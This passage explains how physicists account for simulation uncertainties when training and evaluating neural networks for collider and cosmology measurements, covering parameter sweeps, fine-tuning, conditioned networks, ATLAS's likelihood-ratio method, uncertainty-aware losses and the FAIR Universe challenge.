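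Some of the difference between two retrained networks also comes from their random starting weights, which lead to slightly different scores even after training on identical events. To isolate the effect of the simulation, physicists have to train several networks per variant and average them. This is usually unnecessary for estimating the uncertainty of a measurement. Nachman's argument about fixed functions implies that physicists can measure how one classifier responds to each variant without retraining it.

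### Comparing two programs

Sweeping parameters can't capture all the uncertainty in the parton shower and hadronisation, because part of it is about the model itself. In the usual two-point comparison, physicists take the difference between two generators' results as the uncertainty.

The size of the difference depends on the choice of programs. For the network that Butter and colleagues trained on Pythia, the AUC differs by 0.044 between Pythia and Sherpa jets and by 0.096 between Pythia and Herwig jets.

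The difference between two programs is also a poor measure of how far either is from the truth. Suppose their errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution around the correct result. The first program's error then exceeds the difference in 35% of cases, close to the 32% expected if the difference were a standard deviation. But it exceeds twice the difference in 17% of cases, rather than the expected 5%, because two wrong programs sometimes agree by chance. Real generators share theoretical approximations, and physicists tune them to some of the same measurements, so their errors are probably not independent and their agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy.

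Ghosh and colleagues caution that many nuisance parameters involve guesswork and have no strict statistical meaning. For example, physicists can define a fit parameter that is 0 for Pythia and 1 for Herwig and interpolate between them, but the true physics may not lie anywhere between the two.

### How the cost grows

If a simulation has 20 uncertain parameters, moving each one up once and down once with the others fixed requires 40 variants plus the original, or 41 simulated sets. If physicists train ten networks wherever they need one, to average out the effect of random starting weights, the three practices require the following computation.

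| Practice | Simulated sets | Trainings |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, evaluated on every variant | 41 | 10 |
| One classifier, trained on the mixture | 41 | 10 |
| A new classifier for each variant | 41 | 410 |

Varying one parameter at a time misses combined effects. Two parameters that each shift a result by 2% might together shift it by 6%, or cancel. There are 190 pairs among 20 parameters, and trying all four combinations of up and down for each pair adds 760 sets. A full grid with three levels for every parameter has $3^{20}$ points, about 3.5 billion.

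Each variant also has to be large, because its own random fluctuations add to the statistical uncertainty of a comparison with real data. If the simulated sample is $k$ times as large as the real one, these fluctuations multiply the uncertainty by $\sqrt{1+1/k}$. Novák, Hahnfeld and Morgan (2026) write in *G4HepEm* that simulated events typically outnumber recorded ones by a factor of two to three, which increases the uncertainty by 22% to 15%. According to *Jevons' Paradox and Fast Generative Simulation for HEP* (2026), the LHCb experiment needs ten times as many simulated events as recorded ones, which would reduce the increase to 5%.

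Simulation already takes up much of the LHC's computing. According to Novák and colleagues, ATLAS used about 38% of its processor hours for detector simulation before Run 3, the collider's current running period, which began in 2022. That was more than it used for event generation, reconstruction and analysis combined, and some measurements still lacked simulated events. ATLAS gave a share of around 40% in a 2020 design report on its computing. *Machine learning in LHCb Simulation* (2025) reports that simulation has taken more than 90% of LHCb's computing since Run 2, with up to 60% of the simulation time going to the calorimeter, the part of the detector that stops particles and measures their energy. For CMS, the HEP Software Foundation estimated around 2017 that simulation cost 5 to 10 million US dollars a year in hardware and operations.

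Simulating the detector for one ATLAS event takes 1 to 10 minutes of processing (Campana, 2017). Generating the collision often takes less time. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) reports an average for ATLAS that corresponds to about 15 seconds on a typical processor core. At 1 to 10 minutes per event, a set of 10 million events takes 19 to 190 years on one core, and 41 such sets take roughly 800 to 8,000 years. Large computing centres can do that for an important measurement, but not routinely for every analysis, and simulating the full grid is not feasible.

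The pressure on computing resources will increase when the upgraded collider, the High-Luminosity LHC, delivers about ten times as much data as all earlier runs combined. Novák and colleagues also expect CMS's new calorimeter to triple the experiment's simulation time per event unless the software improves.

### Cheaper ways to make variants

Physicists can often produce a variant without simulating new events. One method is to give each existing event a weight. If $h$ is the generator's record of everything that happened in the event, the weight is

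$$w = \frac{p(h|\theta')}{p(h|\theta)},$$

the probability of that history with the new parameter value divided by its probability with the old one. A histogram of the weighted events then shows what the simulation would predict at $\theta'$. The particles that reach the detector stay the same, so there is no need to simulate the detector again. This works well for quantities that enter the generator as explicit probabilities, such as the distributions of quarks and gluons inside the proton.

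Weighting also cancels most of the statistical noise in the difference between two predictions, because both use the same events. With independent samples of 10,000 events each in a bin, that difference would fluctuate by about 1.4%, enough to hide a real effect of 1%.

Large parameter changes, however, reduce the effective sample size. If a parameter shifts a normally distributed quantity by $\delta$ standard deviations, $n$ weighted events give about the same statistical precision as $n e^{-\delta^2}$ unweighted ones. The effective sample is 78% of the original for a shift of half a standard deviation, 37% for one and under 2% for two. Weights also cannot supply events that the original settings never produce. They are of little use for a change in the detector's material, because a particle shower involves so many random steps that the product of all the probability ratios would vary enormously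 from event to event. Physicists also cannot calculate the ratio between two different generators from the programs' formulas, because the generators do not record the same sequence of steps.

The other method changes the reconstructed quantities. To vary the tau energy scale by 1%, physicists multiply the tau's measured momentum by 1.01 and recalculate everything that depends on it, including the momentum attributed to the neutrinos. Ghosh and colleagues produced the variants for their Higgs study this way. They warn that selection cuts must come after the shift. If the analysis requires at least 30 GeV, a tau measured at 29.8 GeV passes after a 1% upward shift, so discarding it beforehand would make the count wrong.

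Shifting can reproduce the effect of a miscalibrated detector, but not the effect of a change in the underlying process. Multiplying a jet's energy by a constant does not change the number of particles it contains, which is what differs most between generators. In cosmology, no such correction turns a map from the code Gadget into one from Ramses. For these effects, physicists have to rerun the simulation.

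Researchers can at least make the simulation faster. Novák and colleagues developed G4HepEm, which handles electrons and photons more efficiently within Geant4. It reduced the time to simulate top-quark events by 16% for ATLAS and 14% for the current CMS detector, with nearly unchanged results. *AtlFast3* (2021) describes ATLAS's fast simulation, which replaces the slowest steps with approximations and needs only a fifth of Geant4's processor time. With it, 41 simulated sets take about as much processor time as eight full ones. The fast and full simulations agree to within a few percent in most cases, which is good enough for many purposes, but the difference can exceed the effect that a sweep is meant to measure.

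Some fast simulation methods are unsuitable for a sweep. In *An investigation of fast simulation techniques for pion showers* (2026), a full simulation of one pion in a prototype calorimeter took 41.5 seconds, and a fast method took 23 milliseconds. The fast method draws new showers from a smoothed distribution of recorded ones, so it has no physical parameters, such as the thickness of a layer, to vary. Faster simulation also doesn't necessarily free up computing time. *Computing and software for LHCb Upgrade II* (2025) reports that around 75% of LHCb's simulated events now come from fast techniques, yet simulation still uses around 90% of the experiment's offline processing power.

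### Random parameters for every event in GADGET II

A grid is unnecessary if every simulated event gets its own random parameter values. In *Object Detection with Deep Learning for Rare Event Search*, Wheeler, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) used this form of mixing for GADGET II, a gas-filled detector at Michigan State University that records the tracks of particles from decaying nuclei. They were looking for a very rare decay of magnesium-20 that releases a proton and an alpha particle almost simultaneously. Measuring this decay helps determine the rate of a nuclear reaction in X-ray bursts on neutron stars. They had no labelled real examples for training.

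They first adjusted seven parameters of the simulation until it reproduced common decays in the real data. These were the gas pressure, the amplification of the signal, the spread of the charge along and across its drift direction, the dispersion of charge on the readout surface, the threshold of the readout pads and the particle energy. For each simulated event, they then drew every parameter from a normal distribution around its tuned value, out to two standard deviations. One training set could therefore cover the whole range, whereas simulating every combination of three levels per parameter would have required 2,187 sets. As few as 200 images were enough, because the network had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

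The network searches each track for two bright spots, where the two particles deposited most of their energy. A simple peak-finding algorithm handles tracks that point straight at the readout surface and look like a single blob. To test the system, two people inspected about 25,000 real events and flagged 271. A closer analysis confirmed 135 of them as candidates, 28 strong and 107 weak. The system found all 135 at its most permissive setting. A stricter setting missed two of the weak candidates but produced about 30% fewer false alarms.

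The network succeeded on real data after training only on simulated events, but this does not show that the random parameters were responsible. Wheeler and colleagues did not train a comparison network with fixed parameters, and the tuning, the earlier training on photographs and the search for a simple, distinctive shape may have contributed as much. Finding 28 out of 28 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 90%, at 95% confidence. Some mistakes were tolerable in this task because people examine the selected events afterwards. To measure how often the decay occurs, physicists would also need to know what fraction of such decays the system misses. They would have to evaluate the system on separate variants to see how that fraction depends on the seven parameters.

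### Fine-tuning at Belle II

Where retraining is necessary, physicists can shorten it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data instead of starting from random weights. *Mitigating Detector Ageing Effects with Graph-Based Multi-Modal Track Reconstruction at Belle II* (Reuter, Brandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this for Belle II, an experiment at an electron–positron collider in Japan. The experiment's main tracking chamber contains more than 14,000 wires that register passing particles. Radiation makes the inner wires less sensitive, and whole readout boards sometimes fail, so tracks have gaps that were absent from the original training data.

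The team simulated the aged detector and fine-tuned a network that groups the signals into tracks. Fine-tuning took 100 passes through the training data, compared with 800 for training from scratch. At this ratio, the 400 additional trainings in the earlier example would take as many passes as 50 full ones. The total would fall from 410 full trainings to the equivalent of 60, although physicists would still have to simulate all 41 sets.

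The table shows results for simulated muons that originate up to a metre from the collision point. Efficiency is the share of true particles that the network finds, and purity is the share of reconstructed tracks that match a distinct true particle.

| Detector and network | Efficiency | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact detector, original network | 74.7% | 97.6% |
| Aged detector, original network | 62.6% | 93.4% |
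| Aged detector, fine-tuned network | 64.2% | 96.1% |

Reuter and colleagues conclude that retraining recovers a large fraction of the lost efficiency, but by these figures it recovers only 1.6 of 12.1 percentage points. It does restore about two thirds of the lost purity. Probably no network could recover most of the missing efficiency, because the aged detector records fewer signals. The conventional algorithm fared worse, and its efficiency fell from 48.0% to 36.2%. The team gives no result for a network trained from scratch on the aged detector, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning is less accurate than training from scratch.

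Belle II also shows when to mix variants and when to retrain. The trigger, the system that decides during data taking which collisions to keep, must keep working when a board fails without warning, so Reuter and colleagues propose training on a mixture of up to 60 random patterns of failed boards, combined with different degrees of wire ageing. When physicists process the recorded data later, they know which parts of the detector were working and can fine-tune the network for that state. The results in the table are only for this later processing.

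### Adapting calorimeter models to new detectors

Fine-tuning can also reduce the computation needed to simulate events. Generative networks trained on Geant4's particle showers can produce similar ones much faster than Geant4, but they normally have to be retrained when the detector's design changes. In *A Generalisable Generative Model for Multi-Detector Calorimeter Simulation*, Raikwar, Piórczynski and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on four calorimeters and adapted it to a fifth. With 1,000 showers from the new detector, it matched the quality of a network trained from scratch on 25,000, in a twentieth of the training time. The initial training used 900,000 showers from each of the four detectors, so the saving depends on reusing the network. Raikwar and colleagues add that training from scratch may work better if enough data are available, because the adapted network retains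 biases from the earlier detectors.

The measured saving depends on how quality is judged. Raikwar and colleagues used the Fréchet physics distance, which compares the distributions of summary quantities such as a shower's total energy. Favaro, Giammanco and Krause (2026), in *A universal vision transformer for fast calorimeter simulations*, tested a similar approach with that distance and with a stricter test, in which a second network tries to tell generated showers from Geant4's. Fine-tuning needed about half as many training steps as starting from scratch under the stricter test, but the saving looked much larger under the Fréchet distance. The factor of 20 may therefore be partly due to a lenient measure, although the two teams used different networks and target detectors.

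Halving the training time is still worthwhile for a large experiment, since the calorimeter part of AtlFast3 alone contains 300 networks. On the hardware of Favaro and colleagues, the initial training became a minor part of the total compute after about six adaptations. Fine-tuning helped less when the new detector differed more from those in the initial training. With all the available training data, it lowered the stricter test's AUC (0.5 is perfect) from 0.683 to 0.645 for a similar detector, but only from 0.799 to 0.789 for a more finely divided one.

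### When earlier training gets in the way

Cosmologists have a similar problem, because simulations that go beyond the standard model of cosmology often take much more computing time than standard ones. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate cosmological parameters from the power spectrum. They trained it on 22,000 standard simulations, then fine-tuned it on up to about 1,400 simulations in which neutrinos have mass. Fine-tuning needed almost ten times fewer of these simulations than training from scratch to reach the same total error over all parameters.

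Most of the total improvement came from parameters that the network had already learned in the standard simulations. Fine-tuning brought little or no benefit for the neutrino mass, the one new quantity the network had to learn, or for $\sigma_8$, which measures the clumping of matter.

Pretraining on the standard simulations did harm when the input was instead the marked power spectrum, which weights regions by their density and is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. When few of the new simulations were available, the fine-tuned network estimated both the neutrino mass and $\sigma_8$ less accurately than a network trained from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. Massive neutrinos and a lower $\sigma_8$ both suppress structure on small scales. The network had learned from the standard simulations to attribute all such changes to $\sigma_8$ and the density of matter, and it had to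 unlearn this before it could identify the effect of neutrinos. An analysis of which inputs the network used supports this explanation. After fine-tuning, the network used the small-scale features it had previously associated with $\sigma_8$ to estimate the neutrino mass instead.

The best network design had spare outputs during pretraining, which it later used for the new parameters. When Krishnaraj and colleagues instead froze the earlier layers and trained only a new final part, negative transfer was so severe that even the total error was higher than without pretraining.

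*Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* applies the same idea to simulations of different quality, first training a network on many that take little compute and then fine-tuning it on a few accurate ones. A parameter sweep would require something close to this, and negative transfer is a risk there too. If a variant changes the data in a way that resembles a change in the quantity of interest, a briefly fine-tuned network may still interpret it as it did in the original simulation. The networks for different variants would then be too similar, and physicists comparing them would underestimate how much the result depends on the simulation.

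## Building simulation uncertainties into a single network

A network trained on a mixture of variants learns an average response because nothing in its input identifies the variant. A conditioned network takes the nuisance parameter $\theta$ as an extra input, alongside the features $x$ of the event. If signal and background have equal weight, the ideal network learns

$$s(x,\theta) = \frac{p(x|\theta,1)}{p(x|\theta,1)+p(x|\theta,0)}.$$

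For each value of $\theta$, the network acts as the classifier that physicists would get by retraining on that variant of the simulation. In the two-feature example, where $\theta$ is the strength $b$ of the second feature, the network would call an event signal if $x_1 + b\,x_2 > 0$. It reaches full accuracy only if physicists feed in the right $b$.

### How the parameter enters the training and the fit

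During training, each simulated event comes with the value of $\theta$ used to simulate it. If physicists make variants by shifting measured quantities, they can reuse the same event with different values of $\theta$ and correspondingly different features. Signal and background need the same distribution of $\theta$, because otherwise the network could use $\theta$ itself to separate the two classes, which would not work on real events. Copies of the same event must not appear in both the training and test data, so Ghosh and colleagues split their events before shifting them.

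Nobody knows the true $\theta$ of the real data, so physicists leave it as a free parameter in the final fit. For each trial value, they run the network on the real and simulated events with that value as an extra input, then histogram the scores and compare the two sets. A real event's score therefore changes with the trial value, whereas in an ordinary analysis it is fixed.

The comparison gives a likelihood $L(\mu,\theta)$, the probability of the observed counts multiplied by the usual penalty for $\theta$. To report the signal strength $\mu$ alone, physicists use the profile likelihood,

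$$L_p(\mu) = \max_\theta L(\mu,\theta), \qquad t_\mu = -2\ln\frac{L_p(\mu)}{L_p(\hat\mu)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the best-fitting signal strength. The profile likelihood pairs each $\mu$ with the $\theta$ that suits it best. In large samples, the values of $\mu$ for which $t_\mu$ is below 1 form the 68% confidence interval. If a change in $\theta$ can imitate a change in $\mu$, many signal strengths fit the data almost equally well and the interval widens.

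Unlabelled events can constrain $\theta$ tightly. In the two-feature example with equal numbers of signal and background events, the covariance of the two features equals $b$. If the true value of $b$ is 1, 10,000 unlabelled real events would determine it to within about 0.02.

With a conditioned network, physicists fill new histograms for every $\theta$, so the counts $N_j$ depend on $\theta$. Ghosh and colleagues therefore keep the factor $1/N_j!$ in the Poisson probability for each bin, which physicists normally drop because it is constant. Even with this factor, the likelihoods at two values of $\theta$ are probabilities of two different summaries of the data. Suppose that 200 events fall into two bins, 100 in each at one value of $\theta$ but 180 and 20 at another, and that the prediction matches the counts perfectly both times. Then $-2\ln L$ is lower by 1.0 in the second case, a difference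 that normally marks one standard deviation, although both values describe the data equally well. Physicists can avoid this problem by comparing every hypothesis with the same fixed reference, as ATLAS does in the method described further on.

### Tests on a toy example and on Higgs decays

Ghosh and colleagues compared four classifiers: one trained only at the nominal $\theta$, one trained on a mix of variants, one trained with an adversary to make its score independent of $\theta$, and one conditioned on $\theta$. They first tested these on their toy example, in which $\theta$ sets the direction from the background events to the signal events. They generated 42 million events at 21 values of $\theta$ and gave each background event 100 times the weight of a signal event to mimic a rare signal.

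When the true value is $\pi/2$ instead of the assumed $\pi/4$, the fixed classifier's AUC drops, while the conditioned classifier's stays at 0.978 if it is given the correct $\theta$. The profile likelihood is a fairer test because it estimates $\theta$ from the data. At $\pi/4$, the conditioned and fixed classifiers gave equally precise measurements of $\mu$, and the other two did slightly worse. At $\pi/2$, only the conditioned classifier kept its precision. With the fixed classifier, the fit could not distinguish $\theta=\pi/2$ from $\theta=0$ because both values produce the same histogram of scores.

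The toy problem is an unfavourable case for the adversary because a score independent of $\theta$ would not separate signal from background at all. The mixed classifier ranks events in nearly the same order as the fixed one, so its small disadvantage at $\pi/4$ probably comes from how its scores are spread over the ten bins.

For a more realistic test, the team used simulated ATLAS events from an earlier public challenge on Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, with 29 features per event. The nuisance parameter was the tau energy scale. They trained the conditioned, mixed and adversarial networks at 24 values between 0.7 and 1.4, and the baseline only at 1. The conditioned classifier consisted of two networks, one for values below 1 and one for the rest, so that the team could train one longer than the other if necessary. They also trained separate networks at 0.8 and 1.1 to see what was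 achievable at those values.

At the nominal value, the conditioned network, with its extra input, performed as well as the baseline, and the mixed and adversarial networks were slightly weaker. At 0.8 and 1.1, the baseline lost precision, while the conditioned network did as well as the networks trained specifically for those values.

The practical benefit depends on the size of the error. Shifts of 10% and 20% are much larger than the 1% uncertainty on the tau energy scale in the data set of Benato and colleagues. For a well-calibrated detector, the best classifier changes little within the allowed range, so the gain is small. Ghosh and colleagues also used the same events to build both the predictions and the "observed" data, because their sample was too small to divide further. Their comparison therefore shows the average precision of each method without the errors that a limited simulation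 would add.

The network was tested with only one nuisance parameter, although extending it to several was expected to be straightforward. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* concludes that conditioning on every nuisance parameter of a real analysis is infeasible. Experiments usually simulate each parameter at only three values, the nominal one and one standard deviation above and below it, which is too few for a network to learn how the data depend on that parameter. They also vary one parameter at a time, so the network has no examples of combined changes. Even with such examples, nobody could check the network's interpolation throughout a space of a hundred dimensions or more.

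### A likelihood for each event in ATLAS

ATLAS instead trains many simple classifiers and combines them with a formula. The approach belongs to neural simulation-based inference, in which networks trained on simulations estimate likelihoods or likelihood ratios directly. ATLAS developed it for off-shell Higgs bosons, which here have a mass far above the usual 125 GeV and decay into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons.

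In this region, the Higgs process and the background interfere strongly. If $S$ and $B$ are the rates of signal and background alone and $T$ is the rate of the full process including interference, the interference term is $T-S-B$. It grows with the square root of the signal strength, so the expected rate is

$$\mu S + \sqrt{\mu}\,(T-S-B) + B = (\mu-\sqrt\mu)\,S + \sqrt\mu\,T + (1-\sqrt\mu)\,B.$$

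The shape of the data therefore changes with $\mu$ in a way that no single score can capture. The best score for distinguishing $\mu=0$ from $\mu=1$ is not the best for distinguishing $\mu=1$ from $\mu=2$.

The same formula holds for the density at each point $x$. ATLAS divides this density by a fixed reference density $p_{\text{ref}}$ built from signal processes, so it needs only the ratio $p_J(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for each process $J$. To estimate each ratio, it trains a classifier to separate process $J$ from the reference and converts the classifier's score $s$ into $s/(1-s)$. The reference cancels when the fit compares two signal strengths. Since every event contributes its own likelihood ratio, the fit needs no histogram in the region where the signal matters.

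Nuisance parameters enter as correction factors. The contribution of process $J$ to the likelihood of an event is multiplied by

$$\prod_k G_J(\theta_k)\,g_J(x,\theta_k),$$

where $G_J$ is the change in the process's total rate and $g_J$ is the change in its density at $x$. To find $g_J$, ATLAS trains further classifiers to separate the nominal simulation from the variants in which $\theta_k$ is one standard deviation up or down. A smooth function then interpolates between the three known values for each event. Beyond one standard deviation it continues exponentially, so if the density at $x$ rises by 10% for a shift of one standard deviation, it rises by 21% for two.

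The product form assumes that the effects of different parameters are independent. If two errors reinforce each other, as in the earlier example of two 2% shifts that together produce 6%, the product leaves out the extra effect. Physicists already make this assumption in histogram analyses, and the networks do not remove it.

### Checking and paying for the networks

An inaccurate density ratio biases the result, so ATLAS averages the outputs of many networks, each trained on a different random selection of the simulated events. The spread of these outputs also shows how much the result depends on the limited number of simulated events and the random starting weights. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024), which applies the method to real data, used 100 to 700 networks for the density ratio of each process. The randomness left after averaging added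 less than 0.01 to the uncertainty on the signal strength.

ATLAS then put the averaged ratios through several closure tests, which check whether a method recovers a known answer:

- It weighted the events of one simulated sample by the estimated ratio and checked that they reproduced another sample's distributions, including those of quantities that the networks had not received as inputs.
- It trained a second network to tell the weighted sample from the real target sample, and this network did no better than guess.
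- It compared scores with actual proportions. Among events with a score near 0.8, about 80% should come from the first class.
- It ran the entire fit on simulated data with known signal strengths and recovered the correct values.

All four tests compare the networks with the simulation used to train them. In a further check, ATLAS replaced the Sherpa simulation of the largest background with one from another generator, Powheg, and the fit still returned the correct signal strength. The two generators calculate the initial collision to the same order of approximation and differ mainly in the parton shower, so this check tests only one kind of error.

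The method requires a lot of computation. A demonstration with three processes and two sources of uncertainty took about 4,000 GPU hours. A full analysis usually has 10 to 20 processes and 100 to 200 sources of uncertainty. If every source changed the shape of every process, the analysis would need 2,000 to 8,000 groups of networks for the nuisance parameters alone, although many sources affect only a rate or a single process. In the fit, maximising the likelihood once takes around ten minutes on a processor core with a few thousand selected events, but around ten hours and 100 gigabytes of memory with a few million.

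### What ATLAS gained

On the same real data, the new analysis raised the expected significance of off-shell Higgs production from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the observed significance from 0.8 to 2.5. The expected values are the better measure of the improvement, because the observed value partly reflects luck. If the Standard Model is correct, only 11% of repeated experiments would give a result this strong with the new analysis. The signal strength was 0.87 (+0.75/−0.54), compared with 0.79 (+1.21/−0.77) in the histogram analysis.

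Very little of this gain comes from handling the simulation's errors better. The ATLAS Collaboration included 127 nuisance parameters, but they contributed only 0.17 to the upward uncertainty, against 0.73 from the limited number of events. Independent uncertainties add in quadrature, so removing the systematic part would only reduce the total from 0.75 to 0.73. In the simplified demonstration, part of the improvement came from using a different score for each signal strength and part from not grouping events into bins. The measurement shows that the method can be used with more than a hundred nuisance parameters on real data, but it is a weak test of how well the method accounts for them, because the precision was limited mainly by the number of events.

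### Training on the final uncertainty

Minimizing cross-entropy trains a network to separate signal from background, but physicists want a small uncertainty on $\mu$. When systematic errors are large, the best classifier does not necessarily give the smallest uncertainty, so some researchers use the expected uncertainty itself as the loss.

For a histogram with one nuisance parameter, they can calculate it from the predicted counts. Let $\lambda_j = \mu S_j + B_j$ be the prediction in bin $j$, and $D_j$ its change when $\theta$ moves by one standard deviation. The entries of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, are

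$$I_{\mu\mu} = \sum_j \frac{S_j^2}{\lambda_j},\quad I_{\mu\theta} = \sum_j \frac{S_j D_j}{\lambda_j},\quad I_{\theta\theta} = 1+\sum_j \frac{D_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

and inverting the matrix gives the expected variance of the signal strength,

$$\sigma_\mu^2 = \frac{1}{I_{\mu\mu} - I_{\mu\theta}^2/I_{\theta\theta}}.$$

The subtracted term is large if changing $\theta$ affects the bins in much the same way as changing $\mu$. In the earlier case of 100 signal and 400 background events in a single bin, the statistical uncertainty on $\mu$ is 0.22. A 5% uncertainty on the background raises the total to 0.30. If the histogram has a second bin that contains 2,000 background events and no signal, and shares the 5% uncertainty, the total falls to 0.24, because the count in the second bin constrains the background in the first. A network trained to minimize $\sigma_\mu$ can learn to sort events into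 bins that help in this way, whereas training with cross-entropy doesn't reward it for doing so.

De Castro and Dorigo introduced such a loss in *INFERNO* (2018). Each training step passes a batch of simulated events through the network, fills a histogram, computes the expected variance and adjusts the weights to reduce it. With an ordinary histogram, a small change in an event's score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. Layer, Dorigo and Strong explain in *Application of Inferno to a Top Pair Cross Section Measurement* (2023) that the algorithm therefore replaces the histogram with a softmax function, which assigns each event partly to several bins. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano report that the method did better than even an ideal classifier on artificial data with up to three nuisance parameters.

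*Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) tests a related loss on a realistic model of the CMS Higgs-to-tau measurement. The study covers one year of data taking, decays with one electron and one hadronically decaying tau, and 86 of the 224 nuisance parameters that apply to this selection. CMS calculates the loss from the true histogram but substitutes an artificial gradient that can push events across bin edges. It first trains the network with cross-entropy, because networks trained only on the final uncertainty tend to put nearly all events into a few bins.

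The table gives the expected uncertainty on the Higgs signal strength, upwards and downwards.

| Loss | Two classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.62 / −0.60 | +0.49 / −0.47 |
| Final uncertainty | +0.47 / −0.44 | +0.42 / −0.40 |

With two classes, the new loss reduced the uncertainty by 25%. The statistical part rose from 0.29 to about 0.31, but the systematic part fell by roughly a third. The largest source of uncertainty was a correction to the simulated Z bosons that decay to two electrons or two muons, and its effect fell by almost 60%. The Z decays to electrons look similar to the signal in one input, the mass of the visible decay products. After training on the final uncertainty, the network relied much less on that input.

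The 25% figure overstates the benefit for a real analysis. CMS already uses several classes in its published measurement. With seven classes, cross-entropy reaches 0.49, close to the 0.47 of the new loss with two. Against this stronger baseline, the improvement is 15%. When CMS measured the two main ways of producing Higgs bosons separately, the uncertainty fell by 12% for gluon fusion and 16% for vector boson fusion. Most of the improvement for vector boson fusion was statistical. It arose because the new loss better matches the purpose of the measurement, and had little to do with systematic errors. All these numbers are expectations calculated from the simulation and the background model, without a fit to the observed data.

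The CMS Collaboration also describes how the method could backfire. The simulation may have an unidentified error that the uncertainty assigned to something else happens to cover. Training on the final uncertainty moves the measurement towards events where the assigned uncertainty is small, and the unidentified error may be just as large there but no longer covered. Random fluctuations in the variants cause a similar problem, because the network may favour events whose assigned uncertainty is small only by chance.

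### The FAIR Universe challenge

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different data sets, which made the methods hard to compare. The FAIR Universe challenge gave everyone the same task, using the simulated Higgs-to-tau data of Benato and colleagues. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's six nuisance parameters. Three distort the features: the tau energy scale, the jet energy scale and a contribution to the missing momentum. The other three change the rates of the total background, top-quark pairs and pairs of W or Z bosons. Participants received a program that could apply any combination of these changes.

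For each simulated experiment, a submission had to return a 68.27% confidence interval for $\mu$, whose true value lay between 0.1 and 3. If $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is their coverage, the fraction that contain the true value, the score is

$$-\ln\bigl[(w+0.01)\,f(c)\bigr].$$

The penalty factor $f$ is 1 if the coverage $c$ is within two statistical standard deviations of 68.27% and rises steeply outside that range. With 1,000 experiments, the factor is 1 for any coverage between 65.3% and 71.2%, but about 170 at 60%. Intervals that are too wide incur a smaller penalty than ones that are too narrow, because particle physicists consider overestimating an uncertainty less serious than underestimating it.

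The final evaluation used 1,000 trials of 100 experiments each. A team from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna (HEPHY) scored −0.582, and Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois scored −0.576. The organisers declared a tie because the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University came third with −2.16, which corresponds to a penalised width almost five times as large.

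HEPHY's method resembles that of ATLAS. One classifier estimates the density ratios of the four processes, and a formula accounts for the three rate parameters. For the three parameters that distort the features, further networks learn how the density of each process changes at each $x$. They represent the logarithm of this change as a polynomial with linear, quadratic and mixed terms in the parameters. The mixed terms let the model describe two distortions that reinforce each other. HEPHY could train them because the challenge's program can shift several parameters at once, while each ATLAS simulation shifts only one. HEPHY's intervals were 20% narrower than those from histograms of classifier scores, and training took 200 hours on a processor core.

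Elsharkawy kept the histogram and tried to make the classifier's inputs more stable. He first trained normalising flows, which are networks that learn a probability density, to assign high density to one class and low density to the other. Each flow therefore concentrates on regions typical of its class. He then trained a classifier on the flows' outputs and the original features, using 1,000 data sets with random values of the nuisance parameters. He estimated $\mu$ and the two energy scales by fitting the histogram of the classifier's scores. To determine the interval, he measured how far the estimates scatter in simulated experiments at many known values of $\mu$. The training took 10 hours on a graphics processor.

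The tie weakens the case that a network needs the nuisance parameters as inputs. Elsharkawy's classifier doesn't receive $\theta$ and is trained on mixed variants, an approach that did worse than conditioning on $\theta$ in tests by Ghosh and colleagues. Better inputs and carefully calibrated intervals evidently made up for the difference. Benato and colleagues note that the two winners' results are only weakly correlated, so combining the methods could probably do better than either alone.

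The finalists cut off their intervals at 3, the largest signal strength in the contest, which made the intervals narrower near that limit. This cutoff would not carry over to a real measurement.

### Errors that nobody has parameterised

Every method in this section depends on a list of possible errors, and an error missing from that list can bias the result. In the two-bin example, the simulation predicts 100 signal and 400 background events in the first bin and 2,000 background events in the second. The only nuisance parameter scales the background in both bins together. Suppose the real background is 10% higher than simulated in the first bin but matches the simulation in the second, so the data contain 540 and 2,000 events. Because the second bin agrees with the simulation, the fit leaves the nuisance parameter at its nominal value and attributes the 40 extra events in the first bin to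 the signal. It returns $\hat\mu = 1.40$ with an uncertainty of about 0.25, although the true value is 1.

Without the second bin, the estimate would be equally wrong, but its uncertainty would be about 0.31. Adding the bin reduces the uncertainty but not the error. The same can happen with any method that narrows the interval by constraining the listed parameters more tightly.

Of the tests described so far, only ATLAS's change of generator could have detected such a failure. Ghosh and colleagues varied the same energy scale in the test as in the training, the CMS study took its expected data from its own model, and the FAIR Universe challenge distorted its data with the program it had given to participants. ATLAS's change affected one background. The fit determines that background's overall rate from real data, separately for events with no jet, one jet, and two or more, so the test mainly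 checked whether an error in the background's shape would bias the result.

The fit can correct an error in the simulation if physicists include a parameter for it. In the fit to real ATLAS data, the three factors that adjust the rate of this background were 1.12, 0.85 and 0.90. Keeping the simulated rates would have made the first two wrong by much more than their statistical uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.05.

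A nuisance parameter can also make a result look more certain than it is. A powerful fit may determine precisely where the data lie between Pythia and Herwig, even though the true physics may not lie between them. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* therefore treats it as a warning sign if the data constrain a nuisance parameter much more tightly than its independent calibration does. Physicists can then split the parameter into several parts and check whether the result changes.

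This check would not reveal the error in the two-bin example, because the fit matches both bins exactly and the nuisance parameter stays at its nominal value. To find the error, physicists would need other real events that resemble the background in the first bin and contain no signal.

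## Training a network to ignore differences between simulations

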